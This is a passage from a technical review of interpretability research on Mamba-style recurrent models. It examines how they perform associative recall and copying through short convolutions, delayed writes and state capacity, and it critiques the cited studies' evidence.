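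The paper's interpretation is inconsistent. The abstract says that the dynamics of one-layer recurrent models do not resemble the formation of induction heads, but the results section treats Mamba's bump as a link to attention. The bump is weak evidence for that link, since it also appears in a model that never learns to recall.

### The same test at a fixed state size

Julian Boesch and Andrew Wee made a more controlled comparison in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*. They trained one-layer models of width 32, each with 1,024 numbers in its state, to recall 32 pairs. A convolution of width four added about 500 parameters to the roughly 29,000 already there and did not enlarge the state. A model that picked one of the listed values at random would score about 7%.

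They tested Mamba-2 against layers that use the delta rule. The two updates are, in simplified form:

```
Mamba-2            S_t = a_t S_(t-1)                      + x_t b_t^T
gated delta rule   S_t = a_t S_(t-1) (I - β_t k_t k_t^T)  + β_t v_t k_t^T
```

S_t is the state and a_t is the decay. In the second line, k_t and v_t are vectors computed from the current token, and β_t sets how strongly the layer writes. The term in brackets looks up what the state already holds under k_t and removes some of it before the layer stores v_t there. Mamba-2 can only decay its old state and add to it. A third layer, based on the RWKV-7 model, has a similar removal term that Boesch and Wee could switch off.

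| Layer | No convolution | No convolution, tuned | Convolution | Convolution, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 reference | 15.1% | 17.2% | 59.2% | – |
| Gated delta rule | 51.8% | 87.0% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| RWKV-7, removal term on | 65.3% | – | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| RWKV-7, removal term off | 39.0% | – | 95.8% | 99.7% |

The untuned scores are averages over 10 random seeds, or 20 for the gated delta rule without convolution. The tuned scores use the best learning rate and five seeds.

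At the default learning rate, the convolution substantially improves every layer. The removal term adds 26 points without a convolution but about three with one, and almost nothing after tuning. Boesch and Wee therefore argue that many comparisons between Mamba and other recurrent layers have mostly measured whether the other layer had a convolution.

Adding decay to the delta rule made no measurable difference. The delta rule scored 56.1% without decay and 51.8% with it, a gap well within the variation between seeds: individual runs without decay scored from 9% to 93%. In an earlier comparison with three seeds, decay had appeared to lower the score by 32 points. Boesch and Wee withdraw that estimate in their results but repeat it in their discussion.

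The main caveat for the Mamba-2 row is that Boesch and Wee wrote their own simple implementation, which trains poorly. The official Mamba-2 code, with its convolution and the same state size, reached 86.7% at the default learning rate and 95.5% after tuning. They don't report running the official code without a convolution, so the 17.2% may also understate what Mamba-2 can do.

### Why the two studies disagree

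Tuning explains part of the disagreement. In the gated delta-rule layer, it reduces the convolution's advantage from about 47 points to 13, which supports Okpekpe and Orvieto's warning. In the Mamba-2 reference, it barely changes the advantage. But Boesch and Wee tried only three learning rates, spanning a factor of ten, for the layers without convolution, so they could have missed a narrow range between those rates that works.

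State size probably matters too. When Boesch and Wee raised the width to 128, every layer solved every version of the task. A convolution may therefore help most when memory is scarce. Okpekpe and Orvieto don't give the width, sequence length or number of pairs for their 98% result, so it's unclear how scarce memory was in their test.

They also used the original Mamba. Mamba-2 fades everything in a head's state at the same rate, so the state holds less information about the order in which tokens arrived, and a layer without a convolution may need that information.

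The tasks also differ in where the model answers, which neither paper discusses. In standard MQAR, the model answers at the query, where it can compute C from the key. Boesch and Wee put a masked slot after each queried key and train the model to fill it. The current token at that position is always the mask, so a single Mamba-2 layer without a convolution computes the same C whichever key came before. In this format, the layer needs the convolution to read the right pair as well as to store it.

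The delta rule can get around this. When the query A arrives, the update looks up what the state holds under A, and the result affects the state the layer reads one token later. This could explain why tuning rescues the delta-rule layer but not Mamba-2, although Boesch and Wee didn't test it.

These differences make the 98% and the 17.2% compatible, but they don't explain the near-zero scores of Arora and colleagues, who also used original Mambas, tried several learning rates and had no masked slot. One remaining difference is that their task trains the model on a single answer per sequence, while MQAR trains it on several. The most useful next experiment would be to train the official versions of both Mambas without convolution on standard MQAR, with a small state and a finely spaced range of learning rates.

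### How much of its state a model uses

Removing the convolution doesn't change the size of the state, so a drop in recall can't come from a smaller state. Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, propose a way to measure how much of the available state a trained layer uses.

The layer can be treated as a matrix T that turns a sequence of inputs into a sequence of outputs, much like the hidden attention map. For any position i, one block of T connects all the inputs before i to the outputs from i onwards, so it contains all the influence that earlier inputs have on later outputs. The block's rank, the number of independent directions in it, is the size of the smallest state that could carry that influence. In Mamba, T changes with the input, so the rank gives only a lower limit on that size.

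If a channel's 16 slots all fade at the same rate, and the layer writes every token across them in the same proportions, the slots hold 16 scaled copies of one number, so the rank is 1.

Real matrices rarely have an exact low rank, so Parnichkun and colleagues use a smoother measure:

```
p_m = σ_m / (sum of all σ)
effective state size = exp( - sum over m of p_m log p_m )
```

The σ_m are the block's singular values, which measure the strength of each independent direction. Four equally strong directions give an effective size of 4. If one direction is much stronger than the rest, the effective size is close to 1.

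In one study, researchers trained small models on MQAR with four kinds of layer: ordinary attention, linear attention (attention without the softmax), and two versions of linear attention with a learned decay. In one version the decay depends on the input, as it does in Mamba. Across models and tasks, accuracy correlated much more closely with effective state size per stored pair than with available state size per pair.

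The measure also distinguishes two kinds of failure. In saturation, the effective size approaches the available size, and only a larger state can fix it. In collapse, the state has enough room, but training leaves most of it unused. With 128 pairs, both versions with learned decay collapsed, while linear attention without decay did not.

A state can have a large effective size without holding the right information. Linear attention used more of its state than the versions with decay, yet in billion-parameter language models it was the worst at recalling word pairs from earlier in the text. Its effective size also didn't drop at tokens that separate one text from the next. Effective size did drop there in the version with input-dependent decay and in the pretrained Falcon Mamba 7B, which suggests that these models can clear old context.

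Parnichkun and colleagues ran their MQAR experiments on simpler relatives of Mamba. Boesch and Wee cite them as finding that many such layers fail at recall without a convolution. Collapse plausibly describes that failure, since filling the state is of little use in a layer that can't join keys to values.

### Starting from weights that resemble attention

If training often leaves the state underused, better starting weights might help. Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024), in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, tried this without changing Mamba's architecture. They first examined a small Mamba that had failed to learn to copy 50-character strings and found that its layers put most of their weight on recent tokens. When they replaced one layer of an eight-layer Mamba with self-attention, the model copied perfectly. They then chose starting weights that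 make a Mamba layer behave more like that attention layer:

| Starting weights | Effect |
|---|---|
| A close to 0 | The state keeps nearly all its contents at each step |
| S_Δ close to 0, plus an offset of 0.54 | The step size is about 1 for every token |
| S_C set to the average of S_B and a random matrix | C_t matches B_s when the two inputs are similar |
| w_0 = 1 and the other convolution weights 0 | The convolution passes on only the current token |

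The strongest change to A starts it at −1/256 in a slot where it would normally start at −2. At a step size of 1, the slot then keeps 99.6% of its contents per token instead of 14%, and still has 82% after 50 tokens.

With no decay and a constant step size, the weight that position t puts on position s simplifies to

```
weight_(t,s) = sum over n of C_t[n] B_s[n]
```

which is linear attention. Every channel has the same weights, and distance no longer matters.

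These starting weights give the layer a lasting memory and a sensible way to match tokens, but they don't contain a recall circuit, because training still has to join each key to its value. Before training, the convolution ignores the previous token, so the layer would match the second A to the first and return A. For copying, Trockman and colleagues assume that earlier layers learn to add position information, which makes each token in the copy resemble the one it should retrieve.

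The experiment covered all 16 combinations of the four settings on copying, with ten seeds each. In the original Mamba, only the change to A had a significant effect, and starting the convolution at the identity seemed to hurt slightly. In Mamba-2, the changes to A and C both helped, and starting the convolution at the identity helped much more, often raising accuracy to 100%.

Trockman and colleagues based the model in this test on Jelassi and colleagues' Mamba. Slower fading helped so much that premature fading now seems a likely cause of the Jelassi model's failure just past its training length.

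The gains were large in other tests too. A four-layer Mamba learned to copy strings twice as long as its training examples, with reasonable accuracy, within a few hundred training steps, whereas Jelassi and colleagues had needed tens of thousands. A two-layer Mamba-2 of width 1,024 could learn to copy strings of around 4,000 tokens, while the default version struggled at 1,000. On MQAR, the default version broke down at sequences of about 900 tokens, while the new version still worked at 1,800.

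Varying the state size gives the clearest evidence about capacity. A Mamba-2 with 32 slots and the new starting weights copied about as well as one with 512 slots and the default weights. Testing only default models would have led someone to overestimate the state needed for this task sixteenfold. A failed training run is therefore poor evidence that an architecture can't represent a solution, even for models without convolution. But Trockman and colleagues kept the convolution in every model, so they don't show whether better starting weights could replace it.

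Pretraining on ordinary text seems to have a similar effect to the starting weights that Trockman and colleagues set by hand. When they fine-tuned a pretrained Mamba with 130 million parameters on copying and recall, it did about as well as a new model with those starting weights. They also used individual layers from a 48-layer pretrained Mamba, one at a time, to initialise all 12 layers of a new model. Some layers helped much more than others. The best ones tended to have correlated B and C weights and very slow decay, much like the hand-set weights.

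### Mamba-3 drops the short convolution

Mamba-3 has no short convolution at all. Lahoti and colleagues attribute this partly to a new update rule, which writes the previous token's contribution again along with the current one:

```
Mamba-2   h_t = α_t h_(t-1) + Δ_t B_t x_t

Mamba-3   h_t = α_t h_(t-1) + (1 - λ_t) Δ_t α_t B_(t-1) x_(t-1)
                            + λ_t Δ_t B_t x_t
```

Here α_t is the decay factor, and λ_t is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token. When λ_t is 1, the rule is the same as Mamba-2's. Lahoti and colleagues describe the new rule as a convolution of width two inside the state update.

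This convolution can't do the job that the short convolution does in recall, because it comes after the layer has multiplied B by x. For the pair A 6, the order makes the following difference:

```
mix, then multiply    (A + 6) stored under (A + 6)
                      = A under A, 6 under 6, A under 6, 6 under A

multiply, then mix    A under A, 6 under 6
```

Only the first version contains 6 stored under A. If Mamba-3 recalls the way earlier versions do, it has to join the key and value somewhere else.

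The other new component is a pair of biases, learned constants added to B and C. They give each match between C_t and B_s a part that doesn't depend on the tokens. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that this makes the layer behave more like a convolution. An early layer could perhaps use it to carry each token one place forward, as in the two-layer circuit, but this is a guess, because they didn't trace how the model recalls.

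Their tests on models with 440 million parameters suggest that the biases matter more than the update rule. The measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Mamba-3 | 15.72 |
| Mamba-3 with a short convolution added | 15.85 |
| Mamba-3 with the old update rule | 15.81 |
| Mamba-3 without biases | 16.49 |
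| Mamba-3 without biases and with the old update rule | 16.68 |

Adding a short convolution makes the model slightly worse. Restoring the old update rule raises perplexity by only 0.09 if the biases are kept. The convolution therefore looks unnecessary for general language modelling. But perplexity averages over all tokens, and only some of them depend on recall. Parnichkun and colleagues found that models with similar perplexity could differ considerably in how well they recalled word pairs.

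Lahoti and colleagues tested retrieval without a short convolution by comparing Mamba-3, which lacks one, with Mamba-2, using models with 1.5 billion parameters. On six tasks that require finding information in real documents, the two models scored within about two points of each other, and each did better on three. In tests that hide a fact in a long text, Mamba-3 usually matched or beat Mamba-2. In one such test with 2,048 tokens, Mamba-3 found the fact 95.4% of the time, compared with 53.8% for Mamba-2, but on a harder version of the same length, Mamba-3 scored 81.4% and Mamba-2 scored 87.4%.

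A large Mamba can evidently retrieve information without a short convolution. But Mamba-3 also changes the biases, the normalisation and the way the state evolves, so the comparison with Mamba-2 doesn't isolate the effect of the convolution. Lahoti and colleagues report no retrieval scores for Mamba-3 with a convolution added back, and no results on MQAR.

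## Interventions on pretrained language models

The small models that researchers patched and retrained had learned only one artificial task. A model trained on ordinary text has more layers and far more to learn, so it could copy from context differently. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) traced the mechanism in Mamba-130M, a 24-layer model trained on a large collection of English text called the Pile, and found that it closely resembles the one in the small models. One layer does most of the copying, and it writes the pair one token late.

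### Tracing one pair through Mamba-130M

The test sequences are random except that one token, A, occurs twice. B, the token after the first A, is the value here, and the model should predict it after the second A:

```
position   1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9
token      A   B   p   q   r   s   t   u   A
```

In this example the two As are 8 positions apart. Wang and colleagues also used distances of 16, 32, 64 and 128, with 128 random sequences for each condition.

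They worked backwards from the answer by path patching. They first took the state of one layer, just before the second A arrived, and replaced it with the state from a run that had a different token in B's place. The change could reach the output by any route except through the states of other layers. They then measured how much B's logit changed. (A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities.)

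Replacing the state of layer 17, counting from 0, had the largest effect at every distance, cutting B's logit by 8 to 10. If the other tokens' logits stay the same, a cut of 8 divides the odds of B by about 3,000. Layer 20 had a smaller effect, which shrank as the distance grew. Most other layers had little effect, although replacing the state of layer 12 cut the logit by about 2 at the two longest distances.

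The state is a sum of separate writes. To find the write that mattered, Wang and colleagues next replaced x_t, the output of layer 17's short convolution, at one position at a time. The last two columns below give the results for B's position and the position after it.

| Distance between the As | Layer 17 state | Layer 20 state | Layer 17 x_t at B | Layer 17 x_t at the token after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
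| 8 | −9.65 | −2.02 | 0.00 | −9.69 |
| 16 | −8.09 | −1.81 | −0.01 | −11.25 |
| 32 | −8.73 | −1.48 | −0.01 | −16.84 |
| 64 | −10.16 | −0.99 | 0.00 | −10.64 |
| 128 | −8.44 | −0.66 | −0.01 | −9.13 |

B therefore enters the state at position 3 in the example, when the model is processing p. Replacing x_t at B had no effect, and replacing it two or three tokens after B changed the logit by about 0.5 at most. These measurements place the write at the token after B, which fits the name Wang and colleagues give the effect, "off-by-one", although one passage in the paper places the write at B.

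The sizes of these effects are less reliable than their positions. At a distance of 32, replacing the single write after B cut the logit by 16.84, while replacing the whole state that contains this write cut it by only 8.73. The paper reports averages but not their spread, so sampling noise may explain part of the difference.

### Layer 17 joins the pair itself

The last step was to find where the information at position 3 came from. Wang and colleagues patched p_t, the input to layer 17's convolution, using two kinds of saved run. One had a different value in place of B. The other had a different first A, so the key no longer matched the query. The table gives the range of logit changes over the five distances.

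| Changed in the saved run | p_t at A | p_t at B | p_t at the token after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.0 | −9.1 to −15.2 | −0.1 to +0.3 |
| Key | −8.3 to −11.4 | −1.5 to +0.7 | 0.0 to +0.2 |

Just before the convolution in layer 17, the key is at A's position and the value is at B's. The convolution combines them at the token after B, using the key from two tokens back and the value from one token back. The previous table shows that this token carries the value just after the convolution.

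This mostly rules out the two-layer circuit in which an earlier layer carries A forward to B, as a previous-token head would, because changing the key would then have had a large effect at B's position. The effects there were small, so this kind of circuit may make a minor contribution, but most of the key's information was still at the key's position when it reached layer 17.

Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers use the same induction algorithm, although they acknowledge they haven't quantified the similarity. The conclusion is fair if it means that both attach a key to its value and later retrieve the pair. But a transformer spreads these steps over two layers, while Mamba-130M does both in layer 17, just as the small recall models did both in a single block.

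The evidence is causal but has gaps. All the patches put corrupted activations into an intact run, so they show that the route through layer 17 is necessary. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether it is sufficient, and they didn't patch the read vector C_t at the second A. Replacing x_t at the token after B changes the content, the write vector B_t and the step size all at once. The key presumably acts through B_t, because a later query has to match B_t, but only a patch confined to B_t could confirm this.

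Their broader claim that the two architectures are similar rests on different evidence. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations into simpler features, and matched each feature in the transformer Pythia-160M with the most similar one in Mamba. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random seeds. This shows that the models represent many of the same things, but it is only a correlation and doesn't show how either model copies.

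### The same shift in a larger model

A one-token delay also appears in Mamba-370M, which has 48 layers. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied prompts like this one:

```
Then, Anna, Ben and Carl went to the park.
Carl and Anna gave a book to
```

The correct continuation is "Ben", the only one of the three who isn't giving the book. The model gets about 96% of such prompts right. The task differs from induction because the text just before the blank didn't appear just before "Ben" earlier in the prompt. The model has to work out which name is missing and retrieve it.

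Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that layer 39 was a bottleneck. They corrupted every layer's ability to move information between tokens, then restored the layers one at a time, choosing whichever helped most at each step, and layer 39 was always the first they restored.

They then compared what each token added to layer 39's state with the state at other positions. The contributions that persisted came from the token after each name. This comparison is only correlational, and either an earlier layer or layer 39's own convolution might have moved the names forward.

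Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used a more precise patch to test whether an earlier layer or layer 39's convolution moves the name to the next position. The convolution's output is a sum of four terms, one for each position in its window, and they corrupted these terms separately. At the position after the name, the term for the previous token mattered. If an earlier layer had moved the name, the term for the current token would have mattered instead, so the shift happens in layer 39's convolution.

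They also controlled the model's answer. For each name, they averaged the convolved vector at the token after it over 50 to 100 prompts. They then subtracted the average for the name in the prompt and added the average for another name. This changed the model's preferred answer to the new name more than 95% of the time. Because they didn't change the vectors at the names' own positions, this is strong evidence that layer 39 relies on the shifted copy. The experiment also tests sufficiency, which the patching of Mamba-130M did not.

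Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on Mamba-130M with two names instead of three. The information about each name also entered the state at the token after that name.

| Study | Model | Task | Where the information enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mamba-130M | Induction on random tokens | Token after the value |
| Wang and colleagues | Mamba-130M | Choosing between two names | Token after each name |
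| Ensign and Garriga-Alonso | Mamba-370M | Choosing among three names | Token after each name |
| *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* | Small models trained on recall | Associative recall | Next key, in nine of ten models |

The results agree even though the models differ in size, training data and task. But all the models use the original Mamba block, so the table doesn't show whether Mamba-2 also delays its writes.

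### Why does the write come late?

Both groups that studied pretrained models say they can't explain the delay, but existing experiments rule out or weaken several possible explanations.

Recall doesn't require delayed writes, since the two-token circuit that Koren and colleagues wrote down recalls perfectly without a delay. The regular layout of recall tasks can't fully explain the delay either. The key or divider after every value gave the small models a reliable signal that a pair had just ended, but Mamba-130M still delays its writes on ordinary text, which has no such signal.

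With a window of at least three tokens, a layer can write the pair at the value or one token later, so chance could explain the timing in any single model. But if both timings were equally likely in each small model, the probability of at least nine out of ten delaying the write would be only about 1%. That calculation assumes the models are independent, which is doubtful because they shared a task and training code. Still, the pretrained models also tend to delay the write.

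Perhaps the layer writes late so that the next token can affect the write. The step size at p depends on p as well as on A and B, so the token after the value could make the write stronger or weaker. In ordinary text, this might help a model distinguish words that are complete or worth storing from those that aren't. The patching of Mamba-130M couldn't detect such an effect because p was the same in the intact and corrupted runs.

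The experiments on Mamba-370M count somewhat against it. The first three names in a prompt are followed by a comma, "and" and a verb, in that order, but vectors averaged at one of these positions also worked at the other two. The identity of the next token therefore can't matter much, at least for names. For names made of several tokens, the persistent contributions came after the first token and not after the last, so the layer doesn't seem to need the whole name. This last observation comes from the similarity plots and is only correlational.

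Another possibility is that the delay separates reading from writing. The original Mamba computes the content, B and C from one convolved vector, so a layer that writes at the value needs the current token both as content to store and as a query to match. A layer that delays its write can use the current token only for reading and the two previous tokens only for writing. This separation might be easier to learn, even though it uses more of the convolution's window. Mamba-2 can convolve the content, B and C with separate weights, so a delay should help it less. If Mamba-2 models delay their writes as often as original Mamba models do, this explanation is probably wrong.

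Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that the convolution weight for three tokens back is always zero in Mamba-370M, which they suspect is due to a bug in the training code. The convolution's window is therefore effectively three tokens wide, and the token after the value is the last position where the window covers the whole pair. This explains why the write isn't delayed further, but not why it is delayed at all, since the weights for the current and previous tokens work normally.

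Two fairly small experiments would narrow down the possible causes of the delay. One would change only the token after B and measure whether the write changes, and the other would train otherwise identical models with the original block and with separate convolutions. Until someone runs them, the delay is well established in the original Mamba, but its cause is unknown.

### Passages too long for the convolution

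The convolution can combine neighbouring tokens, but some retrieval tasks involve longer passages. In MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the model reads four answer options and must output the letter of the correct one. An option can be much longer than the four tokens that a single convolution spans, so the convolution can't combine the whole option with its letter.

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) argues that Mamba models answer multiple-choice questions in two steps, as transformers do. A gather head condenses each option into its last token, usually a line break. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the end of the prompt reads the condensed options and picks out the right one. The paper treats each channel of the original Mamba as a head.

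Researchers tested Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has 64 layers of the original Mamba design. They removed layers from the end until accuracy on MMLU collapsed, then kept the shortest version that still scored well. The last two layers of this shortened model, 35 and 36, were both essential. The researchers then disabled nearly all the channels in those two layers. With only four channels left, the model still scored 52.26%, about 86% of its earlier accuracy and well above the 25% expected from guessing.

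To test what the remaining channels did, Bick and colleagues restricted which tokens those channels could connect. Gather heads could only combine tokens within one option, and aggregate heads could only read the last token of each option. They report that the restricted models were as accurate as the unmodified ones. Since silencing the other channels had already lowered Falcon-Mamba's accuracy, they were presumably comparing against the pruned model before the restriction.

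This is causal evidence that a few channels, connected in the proposed way, are enough in those two layers. Every earlier layer was intact and could already have partly condensed the options, so these channels may not do all the gathering. The experiment also treats each channel as a whole, so it doesn't separate the convolution's contribution from the state's.

Bick and colleagues found similar heads in Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model, but this is weaker evidence about what Mamba learns by itself. Llamba was trained to imitate the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, and its gather and aggregate heads are in the same layers as Llama's, 16 and 17, so it may have inherited the arrangement.

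Disabling 30 of these heads reduced Llamba-8B's accuracy on MMLU only from 60.7% to 58.1%, while disabling the same number in Llama reduced its accuracy from 68.1% to 38.7%. Bick and colleagues infer that Mamba distributes the function over many weak heads that can substitute for one another. The 3-billion-parameter Llamba fits this account less well, because its accuracy fell from 52.5% to 42.6% when the first ten heads were disabled and then barely changed. Alternatively, the larger model may have lost little accuracy because the disabled heads were not the ones that mattered most for MMLU.

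The attention-like maps of Mamba's heads are also smoother than a transformer's. Gather heads pick up tokens from outside the option, and aggregate heads pick up neighbours of the token they need. The maps alone show only that smoother patterns correlate with worse retrieval.

A replacement experiment gives causal support for part of the argument. Bick and colleagues built a version of Llamba by training each layer separately to imitate the matching layer of Llama. This version scored 33% on MMLU. Restoring Llama's layer 17 raised the score to 50%, and restoring just one attention head from that layer raised it to 44%. Restoring most other layers made little difference or lowered the score. Aggregation was therefore a bottleneck in that model, though a Mamba trained as a whole from the start might have learned to avoid it.

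Bick and colleagues present their two-step mechanism as conflicting with the finding that small Mamba models retrieve answers within one layer. They attribute the difference to the use of shallow models and synthetic tasks. But the pretrained Mamba-130M also joins and retrieves a pair within one layer. The length of the passage seems a better explanation. One layer is enough for two neighbouring tokens because they fit inside the convolution's window, but a whole answer option doesn't fit, so a state has to gather it before a later layer can read the result. A model could well use both mechanisms.

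### Removing the channels that matter most

Ablation of channels gives a cruder kind of causal evidence. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested several models on prompts in which one token keeps returning among random tokens:

```
A k m r ... A s d f ... A w b h ... A
```

Here the model could reasonably predict k, s or w, each of which followed an earlier A. All the models gave these tokens more probability than the other tokens nearby. Bajaj and colleagues call this serial recall, and it is induction with several possible answers.

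To find the responsible channels in Mamba-130M and Falcon3-Mamba-7B, they used gradients to estimate how much each channel's output affected the probability of the right tokens. They then set the highest-ranked channels to zero and compared the result with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen channels. The table shows how much the average probability of the right tokens fell.

| Channels removed | Mamba-130M, highest-ranked | Mamba-130M, random | Falcon3-Mamba, highest-ranked | Falcon3-Mamba, random |
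|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67.8% | −91.7% | 11.2% | 35.7% |
| 5% | 98.4% | 6.2% | 92.6% | 11.0% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 58.3% | 90.4% | 38.5% |

The results are clearest when 5% of channels are removed. Removing the highest-ranked channels nearly eliminated recall, while removing random ones did little. At 1%, the results are erratic. Random removal almost doubled the probability of the right tokens in Mamba-130M, hence the negative number, and did more damage than targeted removal in Falcon3-Mamba. At 10%, random removal also did serious damage.

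These experiments show that the selected channels help cause the behaviour, but not that they are specific to it. The ranking selects channels with a large effect on the predicted token, and many of them may be important for predicting anything. A check on ordinary text would have helped settle this. Bajaj and colleagues caution that the channels aren't a one-to-one equivalent of induction heads. The experiment also doesn't show whether a given channel helps to join, store or read a pair.

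### Channels that preserve the first pair

Some channels matter because they forget slowly. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave Falcon-Mamba-7B lists of short statements followed by a query:

```
Tom likes Ruth. Paul likes Emma. ... Tom likes
```

The answer here is "Ruth". Accuracy was highest for statements near the start or the end of the list and lowest in the middle. Psychologists call the advantage of early items primacy and the advantage of late items recency.

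Airlangga and colleagues looked for channels that could carry the first statement to the end. For each slot in a channel, they multiplied the decay factors over the whole list, which gives the fraction of the earliest content that survives. They selected channels in which more than 70% of the slots kept at least 70% of it. These channels were rare and concentrated in a few layers, most of all in layer 17. (This has no particular connection with layer 17 of Mamba-130M, since Falcon-Mamba has 64 layers.)

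They then set the decay factor of these channels to zero during the first statement, in the three layers with the most such channels. A factor of zero erases whatever the channel held before that step. Recall of the first statement dropped sharply, while zeroing the factor in an equal number of random channels had little effect.

This shows that the slow channels play a causal role in recalling early items. The comparison with random channels is less informative than it looks, because most channels lose the first statement long before the query, so erasing it from them early changes nothing. It is more interesting that so few channels, in only three layers, have such a large effect. The effect was more diffuse in Mamba-1.4B, where Airlangga and colleagues had to use looser criteria and intervene in more layers to get a strong effect. With 32 statements the drop was smaller, probably because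 the model recalled the first one poorly even without the intervention.

The study didn't trace how "Ruth" becomes attached to "Tom", and slow decay only preserves the pair once it exists. The task would be a useful test of the delayed write. When every statement contains "likes", the model has to use the name two tokens before the value. If a layer also delayed its write until one token after "Ruth", "Tom" would be three tokens back, where Mamba-370M's convolution has a weight of zero. A model with that limitation would have to write at "Ruth" without the delay or rely on an earlier layer.

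Airlangga and colleagues also recorded step sizes on sequences in which one token repeated at regular intervals. The average step size was smaller when the token repeated more often. They suggest that this explains why recall from the middle of the list was worse when all the statements used the same verb. The evidence is correlational, and their explanation is inconsistent. In one place they say that repetition speeds up forgetting, but smaller steps slow it down, as they say elsewhere.

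### Similar states are weak evidence of induction

The most indirect evidence comes from Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*. They ran Mamba on repeated sequences and compared its recurrent states at matching positions across the copies. The states had high cosine similarity, meaning they pointed in nearly the same direction. Mohan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model recognises the repeated pattern.

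This is only a correlation, and it has a simpler explanation than induction. A state depends heavily on the most recent tokens, which are the same at matching positions, so even a model that cannot retrieve values would have similar states there. Testing for induction requires changing the state and checking whether the prediction changes, as Wang and colleagues did.

Mohan and colleagues also say that Mamba needs longer contexts than a transformer for induction to emerge, citing the state's growth as the context repeats. But a state can grow simply because the model keeps adding to it. In Mamba-130M, the circuit in layer 17 already had its full effect when A and B had occurred together only once, 8 tokens before the query.

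The same paper does contain causal experiments, but they aren't about induction and didn't measure copying. Removing layer 20 of Mamba-130M changed the model's predictions far more than removing layer 19 or 21, and scaling up selected activations in that layer improved average scores on a set of benchmarks. Layer 20 also has the second-largest effect in the induction circuit, which may be a coincidence, because a layer that affects nearly every prediction would probably affect copying too.

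## Capacity: how many pairs fit, and what else makes recall fail

The circuit in Mamba-130M can store one pair and retrieve it 128 tokens later, but Mamba models make more errors as the number of pairs grows. The state may have too few bits to record all the pairs, the pairs may interfere with one another, or training may have failed to teach the model which tokens to store. Old contents also fade, which causes further errors. A larger state provides more bits and reduces interference, but it can't help if the model stores the wrong tokens.

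### Counting bits

Jelassi and colleagues prove a limit on copying by counting states. Suppose a model reads a random string of L tokens from a vocabulary of V and then has to write it out. Once the string ends, the output depends only on the state. Two strings that leave the model in the same state produce the same output, so at least one of the two copies is wrong. There are V^L equally likely strings, which gives

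```
share of strings copied correctly  ≤  number of possible states / V^L
```

If the state is one bit too small for the string, the model fails to copy it at least half the time, and if the state is ten bits too small, the model succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts. These limits hold regardless of how the model updates its state or how many parameters it has.

Recall seems to need less storage, because the model returns only one value. But the model doesn't know in advance which key the query will contain. Koren and colleagues turn this into a proof. Imagine saving the state after the list, running the model from that saved state once with each key, and collecting the answers. If the model is usually right, this recovers nearly every value on the list, so the state must contain nearly all of that information:

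```
bits per number × numbers in the state  ≥  (1 - δ) F log2(V/2) - 1
```

Here δ is the error rate, and V/2 appears because half the vocabulary consists of values. For 16 pairs, a vocabulary of 1,024 and an error rate of 5%, the state needs at least 136 bits, which would fit in five 32-bit numbers. The bound applies to the full Mamba block as well as to simplified versions.

Real models have far more storage than this. Mamba-130M has 24 layers, each with a state of 24,576 numbers, for a total of 589,824. At 16 bits per number, that is about 9.4 million bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries 15.6 bits, so the raw limit is about 600,000 tokens.

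That figure is an overestimate, because one layer does most of the copying and no layer uses every bit reliably. But layer 17 alone could hold about 25,000 tokens at 16 bits per number, or more than 1,500 with only one reliable bit per number.

Copying fails much sooner. The largest Mamba that Jelassi and colleagues tested has a bigger state than Mamba-130M, but it did not copy any shuffled 300-token string correctly. They note that the large models had enough bits to store the text, and conclude that the transformer architecture makes copying easier.

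### Interference as noise

Long before the state runs out of bits, stored pairs start to blur one another. Koren and colleagues calculate how much, using the linear layer without gate, activation or decay. As before, the layer stores values as codes of D numbers and keys as shorter codes of N numbers. Suppose the codes are random and have length 1. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The query matches its own key with strength 1, so the right value scores about 1.
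2. The query also overlaps slightly with every other stored key. These overlaps average zero and have a typical size of 1/√N.
3. Each overlap lets through some of another value. That value resembles any particular candidate answer by about 1/√D, so one stored pair typically changes a candidate's score by 1/√(ND).
4. The changes have random signs and partly cancel. Over F pairs, their variance is F/(ND).
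5. The right value also resembles the wrong candidates a little, which adds a variance of 1/D to their scores.

The total variance is therefore

```
σ² = F/(ND) + 1/D = (F + N)/(ND)
```

Strictly, the right answer doesn't receive the noise in step 5, but Koren and colleagues use the same variance for every candidate to keep the formula simple.

The layer answers correctly if the right value outscores all its rivals. With about V rivals, the highest of their random scores is roughly σ√(2 ln V). The right value scores 1 plus its own noise, so the probability that it wins is

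```
p ≈ Φ( 1/σ - √(2 ln V) )

  = Φ( √( ND / (aF + N) ) - √(2 ln V) )
```

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below z. The constant a accounts for how many stored pairs interfere in a given task. It equals 1 when a trained layer answers a single query after the list.

For a vocabulary of 1,024 and a width of 64, the formula gives:

| Pairs F | Slots N | Noise σ | Strongest rival's typical score | Predicted recall |
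|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 16 | 0.28 | 1.04 | 0.44 |

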